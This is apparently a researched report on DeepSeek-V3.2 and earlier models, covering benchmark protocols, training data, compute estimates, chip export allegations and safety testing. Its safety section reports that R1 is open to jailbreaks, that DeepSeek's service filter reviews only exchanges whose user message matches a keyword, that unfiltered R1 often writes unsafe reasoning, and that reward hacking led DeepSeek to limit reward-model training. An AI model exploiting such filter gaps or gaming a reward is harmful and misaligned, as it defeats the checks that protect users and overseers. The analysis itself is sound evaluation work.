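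The report also shows how much some scores depend on the set-up. On BrowseComp, V3.2 scored 51.4 under ordinary conditions and 67.6 when DeepSeek cleared the record of earlier tool calls each time the model had filled 80% of its context window. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, it scored 25.1 with DeepSeek's prompt and 23.9 with the official one. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 73.1 with an internal framework that DeepSeek has not published. DeepSeek's tests with two public frameworks and in the direct mode gave results between 72 and 74, so the missing framework is much less of a problem.

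Other results are harder to verify. DeepSeek ran MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark, two tests of tool use, in its own environment, which it says may differ slightly from the official one. It doesn't name the commercial search service it used for the search scores. It also doesn't state how many times it ran each question, so readers can't judge whether a gap of one or two points is meaningful.

The report's most prominent results are from four 2025 contests. DeepSeek used V3.2-Speciale, a variant trained to reason at greater length, without tools or internet access. For the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest, it gives an unusually exact protocol:

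1. Speciale generated 500 solutions to each problem.
2. DeepSeek removed those that failed the sample tests or were too long.
3. V3.2-Exp identified solutions in which Speciale had said it could not or would not solve the problem, and DeepSeek removed those too.
4. DeepSeek submitted the 50 remaining solutions with the longest reasoning. The contest allows 50 submissions per problem.

Speciale scored 492 out of 600, enough for a gold medal. The submissions stayed within the contest's limit, but they were selected from 500 attempts, so the score doesn't measure how often the model succeeds on a single attempt. DeepSeek doesn't report that rate for these problems. For the ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest, DeepSeek applied the same filters to 32 solutions per problem, and Speciale solved 10 of 12 problems.

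The protocol for the two mathematics contests is less clear. In both the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and its Chinese counterpart, the model wrote a proof, graded it and revised it until it gave itself full marks or reached a maximum number of revisions. DeepSeek says this process is identical to the one in Shao, Luo and colleagues' *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a DeepSeek paper on mathematical proofs. But that paper describes two such processes. One allows up to eight attempts in a row. The other, which uses far more computing, starts with 64 proofs, checks each 64 times, and produces 512 revised proofs per round for up to 16 rounds. DeepSeek's short description sounds more like the first, but Shao and colleagues used the second for their own IMO result.

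For the mathematics contests, the V3.2 report doesn't state how many starting solutions the larger search used, how many times each was checked or the maximum number of rounds. *Reasoning Cache* (2026), which adapts this search, lists all three as settings an outsider has to choose. The V3.2 report links to inference code, which may supply the missing values. DeepSeek reports a score of 35 out of 42 for its proofs at the IMO but doesn't say who graded them.

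NVIDIA notes that the V3.2 repository includes the final submissions for all four contests so that others can check them. Readers can use these files to check whether the answers are right, but not to find out how many attempts DeepSeek discarded before choosing them.

### V3.2-Speciale

DeepSeek describes Speciale's training in three sentences. The company trained the model only on reasoning data, reduced the length penalty, and added the data and reward method from *DeepSeekMath-V2*. It doesn't say which checkpoint it started from, how long it trained the model, or how far it lowered the penalty.

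The *DeepSeekMath-V2* paper fills part of the gap. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and trained a verifier that scores proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. The model then had to write a proof and assess it, for a reward of

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z)$$

$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is high when the model's assessment of its own work is accurate, so a model can earn some reward by correctly marking its own proof as wrong. $R_{\text{format}}$ requires the answer to follow the expected format. DeepSeek doesn't confirm that it used the same weights for Speciale.

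The "only reasoning data" line could also matter for safety. Read literally, it means that DeepSeek trained Speciale without the data meant to align V3.2 with human preferences. Speciale could still have started from a checkpoint that had already learned to refuse harmful requests, and DeepSeek may have tested whether Speciale refuses them, but the report has no information on either.

In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) offered Speciale for two weeks, without tool calls, through a temporary API address that would close on 15 December, "to support community evaluation & research". Speciale also has its own Hugging Face page under the MIT License, where amgadhasan (2025), in *Super Based!*, thanked DeepSeek on the day of the release. Closing the API did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

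### What it reveals about earlier models

DeepSeek mentions that it has used Keep Routing in reinforcement learning since V3-0324. The earlier account linking that model's gains to reinforcement learning was second-hand. Eight months after the model's release, DeepSeek has confirmed that its training included reinforcement learning and identified one technique. The word "since" implies that R1-0528, V3.1 and Terminus also used Keep Routing.

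The report also specifies that V3.2-Exp's agent training took place only in search and coding environments, a detail the September outline had left vague. It adds some later test results. Terminus and V3.2-Exp had similar ratings on ChatbotArena, where users vote for the better of two answers, though DeepSeek doesn't print the ratings. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than Terminus on an independent long-text test. These results support DeepSeek's original claim that sparse attention did little harm to performance.

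DeepSeek still leaves much about its earlier releases unexplained, including how it first combined two modes in V3.1 and what the "algorithmic optimization" in R1-0528 was.

### Compared with the V3 report

The V3.2 report has about 18 pages before the references and appendices, and it relies on the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* for most of the architecture. It has nothing comparable to that report's infrastructure chapter, only a short section on what the model costs to run.

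The V3.2 report covers post-training at much greater length than the V3 report, which had no counterpart to the agent-task pipeline or the stability changes. But the V3 report gives more of the numbers needed to repeat the training. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, summarises V3's training with a token count and a GPU-hour total. For V3.2, DeepSeek gives no GPU-hour total and says only that post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training.

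## Training data: amounts given, composition withheld

DeepSeek publishes how many tokens it used in each round of continued pre-training, and the figures are consistent with one another, but it says very little about what the text was. Readers looking for a description of V3.2's data have to go back through several earlier documents, none of which names any source.

### Token counts

According to the V3.1 model card, DeepSeek used 630 billion tokens of added text to raise the input limit to 32,000 tokens and, in a second phase, 209 billion to raise it to 128,000. The release note gives the rounded total, 840 billion.

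The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* does not give token totals for V3's two phases, but its step counts and batch sizes imply 62.9 billion tokens for each. The multiples on the V3.1 card, 10 and 3.3, are therefore correct.

| Stage | Steps × sequences × tokens per sequence | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | Batch size varied | 14.8 trillion |
| V3, first lengthening phase | 1,000 × 1,920 × 32,768 | 62.9 billion (calculated) |
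| V3, second lengthening phase | 1,000 × 480 × 131,072 | 62.9 billion (calculated) |
| V3.1, first lengthening phase | Not published | 630 billion |
| V3.1, second lengthening phase | Not published | 209 billion |
| V3.2, indexer warm-up | 1,000 × 16 × 131,072 | 2.1 billion |
| V3.2, sparse training | 15,000 × 480 × 131,072 | 943.7 billion |

The V3.2 totals are also correct if "128K" means 131,072 tokens. With 128,000 tokens per sequence, the sparse stage would total only 921.6 billion.

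These stages imply that V3.2's base model had processed about 16.6 trillion tokens, roughly 11% of them after V3's pre-training. This excludes the warm-up, which trained only the indexer. The total could be about 0.1 trillion higher, because DeepSeek doesn't say whether V3.1 started from V3 before or after V3's context-lengthening phases.

A token count includes repeats, so it doesn't show how much distinct text DeepSeek had. V3.2's sparse stage used 4.5 times as many tokens as V3.1's second phase, and DeepSeek says the data had the same distribution in both. Either DeepSeek had far more long text than it used for V3.1, or it trained V3.2 on some documents several times.

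### Counts by task and subject

DeepSeek does publish the composition of one part of V3.2's training data, the agent tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists the number of tasks of each kind and the origin of their prompts (the instructions given to the model) and of the environments in which the model works.

| Agent task | Number | Share of total | Environment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | 59.0% | Real | Synthetic |
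| Coding | 24,667 | 28.9% | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | 6.9% | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
| General | 4,417 | 5.2% | Synthetic | Synthetic |
| Total | 85,267 | 100% | | |

The total fits the 85,000 prompts DeepSeek mentions in the introduction. The same sentence refers to "over 1,800 distinct environments", which must mean the 1,827 artificial environments for general tasks, since DeepSeek built tens of thousands more for coding.

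These shares describe the collection of tasks and may not match the mix used in training, because DeepSeek doesn't say how often it used each kind. It also doesn't name the GitHub projects the coding tasks came from. It started with millions of pairs of problem reports and fixes, so it kept at most about 1% of them, in languages including Python, Java and C++.

DeepSeek published a table that breaks down R1's fine-tuning data by subject, but it published no such table for V3.1, Terminus or V3.2. The R1 table, in a later version of *DeepSeek-R1*, divides the 804,745 examples into mathematics (395,285), code (211,129), general tasks (177,812), logic (10,395) and other science and technology subjects (10,124). It also gives the average length of the examples in each group, which implies a total of about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek says the logic and science questions came from public textbooks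 and online repositories.

### Where the references lead

A reader who wants to know what text V3.2 learned from has to follow this trail:

1. In the V3.2 report, DeepSeek says that the data for both stages is "totally aligned" in distribution with the 128K extension data used for V3.1-Terminus.
2. The Terminus card has no information on training data, so the next place to look is the V3.1 card. There DeepSeek mentions only "additional long documents" and cites the V3 report for the method.
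3. The V3 report's section on longer inputs covers the number of steps, the batch sizes, the learning rate and the handling of position information. It does not describe the documents. DeepSeek calls the approach similar to the one it used for V2.
4. The same report's page on pre-training data mostly compares the mix with V2's, without figures. The rest is about processing. DeepSeek removed duplicates, packed documents together to fill each sequence, and rearranged text at a rate of 0.1 so that the model learned to fill gaps.

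DeepSeek's most specific statement about its training data is in the later version of the R1 paper, which none of these references mentions for its data. DeepSeek writes there that it trained V3's base model only on "plain web pages and e-books", mostly in Chinese and English, with a substantial amount of mathematics and code. It gives no percentages and names no website, dataset or publisher. The statement covers only V3's data, not the long documents DeepSeek collected afterwards.

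DeepSeek's remark about aligned data is still useful because aligned data, like the shared post-training, makes the comparison between V3.2-Exp and Terminus a fairer test of sparse attention.

DeepSeek's policy page on training methods sorts the data by legal basis. When the page came out, apparently in early September 2025, Chow reported in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the pre-training data was "mainly" public online information and authorised third-party data. DeepSeek repeats the two categories in its 2026 documentation PDF for V3.2, again without naming a supplier.

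The two accounts are compatible, since web pages and e-books can be either public or licensed. But DeepSeek writes in the R1 paper that everything in V3's "cooldown phase", apparently the last part of pre-training, came from web crawling, so any licensed text was presumably used earlier. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on disclosure, notes that DeepSeek doesn't say whether it crawled the e-books or took them from an existing dataset.

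### Did DeepSeek use its customers' conversations?

DeepSeek's statements about user data seem to conflict. In the V3.2 report, it says the prompts for the search, coding and code interpreter tasks were taken from the internet or generated by models, "rather than obtained from actual user interactions". The general agent tasks were entirely synthetic. But DeepSeek says on its policy page that a small portion of the question-and-answer pairs for "optimization training", its term for post-training, is "potentially based on user input". It promises to anonymise this input and lets users opt out.

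Both statements can be true because they cover different data. The one in the V3.2 report is about agent tasks, while the policy covers all post-training. DeepSeek also trained V3.2 on examples of writing, general questions, mathematics and reasoning, but doesn't say where those prompts came from, so some could have come from users. The word "potentially" leaves open whether DeepSeek used any customer input for V3.2.

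DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers to train the model that scored R1's answers for helpfulness. The later version of the R1 paper says that the prompts came from public datasets or from users who had "explicitly consented" to share their data. Under the less strict terms on the policy page, DeepSeek may use a conversation unless the user opts out. DeepSeek may have asked for explicit consent for the helpfulness dataset and applied the opt-out to others, but it doesn't explain the difference.

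The V3.2 report says DeepSeek supplemented the search tasks with examples from its "existing helpful RL datasets", choosing ones where a search tool made a measurable difference. It doesn't say where those datasets came from. If they include prompts from R1's helpfulness data, some user prompts may have reached the search training after all. The similar name isn't enough to establish that, because the R1 dataset trained a reward model and the datasets used for V3.2 may be separate. The report also doesn't make clear whether the 50,275 search tasks include these additions.

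### Allegations of training on rivals' outputs

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. DeepSeek does this openly with its own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to build competing ones. In January 2025, shortly after R1 came out, OpenAI said it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models but did not publish the evidence. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to a US House committee.

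Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract training data from its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 150,000 of them to DeepSeek. The "millions" cited in some summaries of the case refers to all three companies combined.

In the supplement to the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, and again in the later version of the preprint, DeepSeek says that it used no synthetic data to pre-train V3. It acknowledges that some of the web pages V3 was trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly, but says that it did not intentionally include OpenAI-generated data in the cooldown phase. During peer review, DeepSeek also told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples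 from OpenAI's models.

If these statements are accurate, they answer part of OpenAI's first accusation. They don't cover the post-training of V3.1 or V3.2, and they predate Anthropic's accusation. The specialist models that generated examples for V3.2 started from DeepSeek's own base model, but that doesn't rule out other sources of examples.

The 150,000 exchanges that DeepSeek allegedly copied are a tiny amount of text compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens used in pre-training. But they equal almost a fifth of the number of examples in R1's fine-tuning set, so they could matter if DeepSeek used them in post-training. DeepSeek may not have trained on all of them, since it could have collected the answers for testing or thrown most of them away.

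Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers against rubrics (lists of marking criteria). DeepSeek used rubric grading to train V3.2 but doesn't say which models wrote and applied the rubrics. Those models may have been DeepSeek's own. Many developers use rubric grading, so DeepSeek's reported use of it is not evidence for Anthropic's claim.

The dispute is hard to resolve because each side holds different evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have records of which accounts requested which answers, but linking an account to a company takes some inference, and the records can't show how the answers were used. DeepSeek has the training data, which outsiders can't inspect. Testing the finished model doesn't help much, since a model that writes like ChatGPT may have picked up the style from web pages, as DeepSeek suggests for V3.

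If DeepSeek published a list of the models that generated V3.2's training examples, its position would at least become a specific claim. Someone independent would still have to examine the data to confirm it.

### What the composition would show

If a benchmark's questions were in the training data, a problem known as contamination, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. DeepSeek says that V3.2 did not encounter the environments and tools of its tool-use benchmarks during reinforcement learning. It gives no such assurance for SWE-bench Verified, although that benchmark and the 24,667 coding tasks both come from problem reports on GitHub. DeepSeek may have excluded the benchmark's projects, and outsiders could check if it listed the projects it used. The later version of the R1 paper refers to a procedure for screening V3's pre-training data for test questions. DeepSeek doesn't say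 whether it applied the same procedure to the roughly 1.8 trillion tokens it added for V3.1 and V3.2.

A publisher can't find out from DeepSeek's documents whether its books are in the data or, if so, whether DeepSeek licensed them. The "additional long documents" make this more pressing, because 131,072 tokens is about the length of a novel in English. That length doesn't prove that DeepSeek added novels, since long documents also include reports and computer code, and one sequence could contain several documents if DeepSeek packed them together as it had for V3. DeepSeek says on its policy page that it filters out material that may infringe copyright, but not how it identifies that material.

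The mix of languages and sources in training data can help explain a model's behavior, including its biases. DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero mixed languages because V3's data was mostly Chinese and English. It has not said whether the text added for V3.1 and V3.2 has the same balance. Its policy page describes algorithmic and manual checks for statistical bias but gives no results.

Political censorship is a harder case. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of R1's refusals and slanted answers, also tested V3 on 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship in R1. V3 sometimes refused or gave template-like answers favourable to China, but much less often than R1. The researchers chose the prompts based on R1's responses, so V3 was likely to have a lower rate, and the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Since both models have the same base, the difference probably comes from post-training. The behaviour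 they share could come from the web text, the fine-tuning examples they have in common, or both. With a breakdown of the data by source and topic, researchers could begin to separate these causes.

DeepSeek says its automatic filters remove hate speech, pornography, violence and spam from the raw data. It doesn't list instructions for making weapons or malicious software as a separate category, though the violence filter might catch some of them. DeepSeek doesn't publish how much text the filters removed or how often they missed something.

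DeepSeek does not disclose in its documents whether it removed dangerous technical material from V3.2's training data or relied on the model to refuse requests for it. This matters to someone deciding whether to deploy V3.2, because filtering is more important for a model with open weights. Retraining can remove such a model's refusals, but it is generally harder to teach it detailed knowledge that was never in its training data.

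## Training compute: what can be worked out

DeepSeek published both a token count and a GPU-hour total for V3, so readers can use V3's GPU-hours per token to estimate the compute for later models released with only a token count. These estimates are rough. For the training that turned V3's base model into V3.1's, they range from about 150,000 to almost 800,000 GPU-hours, depending on which stage of V3's training the rate comes from.

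### The totals for V3 and R1

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 processor for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 |
| V3 context extension (the two phases for longer inputs) | 119,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 |
| Creating R1's fine-tuning data | 5,000 |
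| R1 | 41,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** |

For V3's pre-training, DeepSeek also gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on the full cluster of 2,048 chips. Multiplying that rate by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the figure in the table.

DeepSeek published the R1 figures in September 2025, eight months after the model, in the supplement to the *Nature* article. It also included them in the later version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper. Training ran on 512 H800 GPUs, for about 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 hours for R1. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the R1 total comes to $294,000.

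The widely reported $294,000 leaves out the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on, as The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* points out. Adding V3's pre-training and context extension raises the total to about 2.93 million GPU-hours, or $5.9 million at the same price per GPU-hour. The $294,000 is about 5% of that total.

Even the larger sum covers only the runs that led directly to the finished models. In the V3 report, DeepSeek says its total excludes earlier research and trial runs on architecture, algorithms and data. The total therefore leaves out the trial models, with up to 228.7 billion parameters, on which DeepSeek tested its load-balancing method. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint during V3's training, so the final run probably contains little wasted time. Any run it abandoned before the final one would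 be missing from the total.

R1's total has similar gaps. The published table counts only H800 hours, so it leaves out the preparatory experiments DeepSeek ran on a 30-billion-parameter model with A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The table also has no entry for the two methods that failed, process reward models and tree search, or for the smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers.

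Research can use a lot of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in V3 and Meta's Llama 3 and estimates the compute used to develop each one. Among those that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. The Decoder reports that outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. These estimates don't necessarily contradict DeepSeek's GPU-hour figure, because renting chips for one run costs much less than buying a cluster, paying staff and running experiments.

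Stanford CRFM gives DeepSeek credit for publishing R1's training time, its hardware and the split between stages. It gives no credit for the amount of compute in the final run, because DeepSeek reports hours instead of FLOP. DeepSeek also scores zero on disclosure of energy use, carbon emissions, water use and compute including experiments.

### Estimating V3.1 and V3.2

DeepSeek published no GPU-hour total with any release from V3-0324 to V3.2. For V3-0324 and R1-0528, it changed the post-training but didn't publish how many tokens that involved, so the added compute can't be estimated from token counts. Compute is easier to estimate for V3.1 and V3.2 because DeepSeek gives token counts for their continued pre-training.

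The simplest calculation applies V3's pre-training rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens to the added training for V3.1 and V3.2. But V3 was trained mostly on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, while the added training used sequences of up to 131,072. V3's context extension, which used longer sequences, took 119,000 GPU-hours for about 126 billion tokens, or 946,000 per trillion, more than five times the pre-training rate.

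| Continued pre-training | Tokens | GPU-hours at V3's pre-training rate | GPU-hours at V3's context-extension rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.1 | 840 billion | 151,000 | 795,000 |
| V3.2, sparse stage | 943.7 billion | 170,000 | 893,000 |

Much of the difference probably comes from attention, because each token in a long text has more earlier tokens to draw on. V3's design requires an unusually large amount of arithmetic for attention when the model generates text. According to *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, attention during generation takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. Training can avoid some of this arithmetic by handling the stored text differently.

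For V3.1, the lower figure is almost certainly too low because all the added training used long sequences. The higher figure may be too high because V3 split its context extension evenly between the 32,000-token and 128,000-token phases, while V3.1 spent three-quarters of its tokens on the 32,000-token phase, which takes less compute per token. V3's two phases were also short, at 1,000 steps each, so any setup time would have inflated the rate.

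V3.2's training compute is harder to estimate. Every sequence was at the longest setting, which would raise compute above V3's average for context extension if the model still used ordinary attention, but sparse attention reduces it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* plots how much sparse attention lowers the cost of running the model but has no such graph for training. The true figure could be anywhere between the two in the table, or possibly outside them.

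### What "10% of the pre-training cost" means

DeepSeek's only statement about V3.2's post-training compute is that its framework "allocates a post-training computational budget exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". If "pre-training cost" refers to V3's original pre-training, the budget was more than 266,000 GPU-hours, over 50 times what DeepSeek reported for V3's post-training and almost twice the total for R1.

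DeepSeek doesn't define "pre-training cost", however, and other readings give different results:

- With V3's context extension included, 10% is about 278,000 GPU-hours.
- With the continued pre-training of V3.1 and V3.2 included as well, it is about 310,000 at V3's pre-training rate and 447,000 at the context-extension rate.
- If DeepSeek meant only V3.2's own continued pre-training, it is between 17,000 and 89,000.

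The last reading is unlikely. It would allow a budget well below what DeepSeek had spent on R1, but DeepSeek presents the 10% as a significant expansion. "Exceeding" sets only a minimum, so the real share could be 11% or considerably more.

It is also unclear what DeepSeek counts as post-training. It doesn't say whether the budget includes training the specialist models, which could easily have used more computing than training the final model. The agent tasks raise the same problem. Filtering the general agent tasks alone took many runs of a large model, with up to 100 attempts per task, and that computing could reasonably be counted as post-training, data preparation or research.

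The same ambiguity affects the comparison with V3. The 5,000 GPU-hours for V3's post-training probably don't include training the internal R1 model that generated many of its training examples, given how long R1's training took. If V3.2's budget includes training the specialists, post-training compute may have grown by much less than a factor of 50.

### Converting to FLOP

A GPU-hour measures how long a chip ran, not how much arithmetic it did. Researchers and regulators usually prefer FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations.

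Epoch AI estimates V3's pre-training from the size of the model and the amount of data. Each active parameter takes about six operations per training token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Epoch AI rounds this to 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Assuming that an H800 can perform 1.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, it calculates that DeepSeek's chips did about 23% of the arithmetic they theoretically could have. This is partly because V3's experts are on different chips, which have to keep exchanging data. Under pessimistic assumptions, Epoch AI calculates that sending tokens to their experts over the slower network would alone have taken more than 11 days of a 55-day run. DeepSeek reduced the delay by doing arithmetic during the transfers and moving much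 of the traffic to faster connections.

Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of understating V3's cost. Epoch AI considers this implausible because the published GPU hours are, if anything, high for a model of this design. Its check takes DeepSeek's token count as given and shows only that the reported hours would have been enough, without inspecting the cluster's records.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. A forum comment in *artemium's Shortform* multiplies 2.8 million H800-hours by 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and assumes that DeepSeek used 40% of that capacity, which gives about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is well above Epoch AI's estimate, mostly because of the 40% assumption. Epoch AI's method is better for V3 because it uses the numbers of active parameters and training tokens, both of which DeepSeek published, and doesn't require a guess about how much of the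 chips' capacity was used.

Applying Epoch AI's formula to all the tokens that V3.2's base model had processed gives about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Post-training at 10% of V3's pre-training compute would raise that to about 4 × 10²⁴, still below the 10²⁵ threshold in European law. The real figure is higher because the formula leaves out the extra attention work on long texts. For post-training alone to make up the difference, it would have to have used almost twice as much compute as V3's pre-training, which is unlikely given that DeepSeek described it as "exceeding 10%".

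The compute used for reinforcement learning is much harder to estimate from outside, as R1 showed. In early 2025, before DeepSeek had published R1's training hours, Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP and that training R1 from V3 cost around $1 million. DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000, less than a third of that. Using Epoch AI's assumption about chip speed, the 512 chips could have performed only about 5.5 × 10²³ operations in 198 hours at full speed, so the compute estimate was too high if DeepSeek's hours are right.

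The R1 preprint didn't give the number of questions in each training step or the number of answers per question, which Epoch AI had already identified as the weak point in its estimate. Epoch AI used figures from an earlier DeepSeek project instead, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, or 65,536 answers per step. The later version of the R1 paper reports 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers per step, for an experiment on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. If R1-Zero's batches were anywhere near that small, they would explain most of the error. The V3.2 report also omits the number of answers per question, so an estimate of its reinforcement learning compute could be just as far off.

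When a developer publishes too little for either method, researchers sometimes infer compute from benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list with data to about mid-2025, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models with known compute. The error was larger for DeepSeek-V2, with an estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a true value of 1.0 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI doesn't use this approach for reasoning models, which rules it out for R1-0528 and the reasoning modes of V3.1 and V3.2. In the list, Epoch AI identifies 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, none of them from DeepSeek.

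### Which chips DeepSeek used

All the GPU-hour estimates above assume H800s. DeepSeek said it trained V3 and R1 on that chip, but the V3.2 report mentions H800s in connection with running the model, which doesn't establish which chip was used to train it. A newer chip would do more computing per hour. Even the H100, from the same generation, could have taken fewer hours because the connections between chips are faster.

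The choice of chip is also a legal and political issue, because the United States restricts exports of advanced processors to China. Its October 2022 rules stopped Nvidia from selling the A100 and H100 there. In June 2025, US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the controls took effect. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. The officials' claim remains unconfirmed.

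Three months later, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100 chips, which it had used to prepare for R1, CTV News reported in *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. This doesn't show that DeepSeek broke the rules, since it could have bought the chips before the ban. Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the H800s before restrictions applied to them, according to The Decoder.

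More serious allegations concern Blackwell chips, which succeeded the H100 and H800 and which Nvidia may not sell in China. In December 2025, the month V3.2 came out, media reports alleged that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips and that the smugglers had taken servers apart before delivery. The Insider's Russian-language article *Китайский стартап DeepSeek обучил новую ИИ-модель* mentions those reports and adds that Nvidia was later said to be planning technology to track the location of its chips.

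In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the chips, but wouldn't explain how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained them. According to The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, Nvidia declined to comment, DeepSeek did not reply, the Chinese embassy in Washington criticised "expansive use of export controls", and a foreign ministry spokesperson said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances. None of these responses confirms or denies the claim, which was about a model DeepSeek had not yet released, not V3.1 or V3.2.

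In November 2026, Unemployment Labs published the first technical evidence, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. A model's weights start as computer-generated values, which training adjusts. Will DePue, who wrote the analysis, recovered traces of those starting values from published weights and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Six models that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. He confirmed the DeepSeek-V4-Flash match on a physical Blackwell chip.

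This is stronger evidence than an anonymous official's statement because others can examine the same weights. But DePue acknowledges that the traces show only which hardware created the initial weights, and that Blackwell's use in training is an inference. The traces are less useful for the 2025 releases. A match with Hopper doesn't by itself show whether DeepSeek used a lawful H800 or a banned H100. V3.1 and V3.2 also inherited most of their weights from V3, so any starting values that survive in those weights would date from 2024, whatever chips DeepSeek used for the later training.

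## Safety testing: what was published and what was not

In 2025, DeepSeek published one detailed set of safety results, covering R1 and V3. It published none with V3.1, V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp or V3.2. In the R1 results, DeepSeek's own service, which has filters around the model, was much safer than the weights anyone can download.

### How the R1 safety report came about

DeepSeek published the safety report in September 2025, eight months after releasing R1's weights, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says that DeepSeek responded to reviewers' comments by clarifying technical details, including the training data and the model's safety. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said that a model's risks are very hard to evaluate unless developers share much of this information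 publicly. Peer review may therefore be the main reason that R1 has a safety report and the later models, which were released without journal review, do not.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the main text of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that R1 is open to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They add that R1's reasoning ability can make a dangerous plan more workable, and that users can fine-tune a public model in ways that weaken its protections. The safety test results are in the article's supplement and in an appendix to the later version of *DeepSeek-R1*.

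At least some of the testing came after R1's release in January 2025. DeepSeek took four of its benchmark scores from HELM, an independent evaluation platform, in April 2025. It may have run its own tests before the release, but it gives no dates for them.

The later version of the paper also adds some details about safety training that the preprint left out. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, each labelled safe or unsafe, and trained a reward model to tell the two apart. It used this reward model and the one for helpfulness only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training against such models can lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek doesn't say what share of the prompts in those 400 steps concerned safety.

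### The filter around DeepSeek's service

DeepSeek calls its filter a risk control system. After each exchange, the system compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's answer to V3, along with a prompt that sets out 11 safety standards. V3 identifies any standards the answer breaks, and the system uses the result to decide whether to retract the answer.

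DeepSeek published the review prompt in full. Its standards cover violence, discrimination, advice on making weapons or controlled biochemicals, cybercrime, self-harm, invented private data and bad medical advice. They also require answers to follow "local policies" and forbid explaining how to get around network restrictions, so "safe" partly means compliant with local rules.

DeepSeek did not publish the keyword list, which matters as much as the prompt because V3 does not review an exchange unless the user's message contains a keyword, however harmful the answer. DeepSeek advises developers who offer R1 as a service to build a similar system, but people who deployed the model in January did not have that advice.

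### Results with and without the filter

DeepSeek compared R1 with V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 on six public safety benchmarks. On five of them R1 scored between 94.8% and 97.5%, close to the other models. Their subjects include social bias, requests for help with crimes or self-harm, and needless refusals of harmless questions.

Results on the sixth benchmark, HarmBench, were very different. R1 scored 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it. V3 scored 67.0% without the filter, GPT-4o scored 72.7% and Claude scored 83.3%. When DeepSeek assessed only R1's final answers, its unfiltered score rose to 58.0%, so R1 often wrote something unsafe in its reasoning before giving an acceptable answer. Anyone running the weights can read that reasoning.

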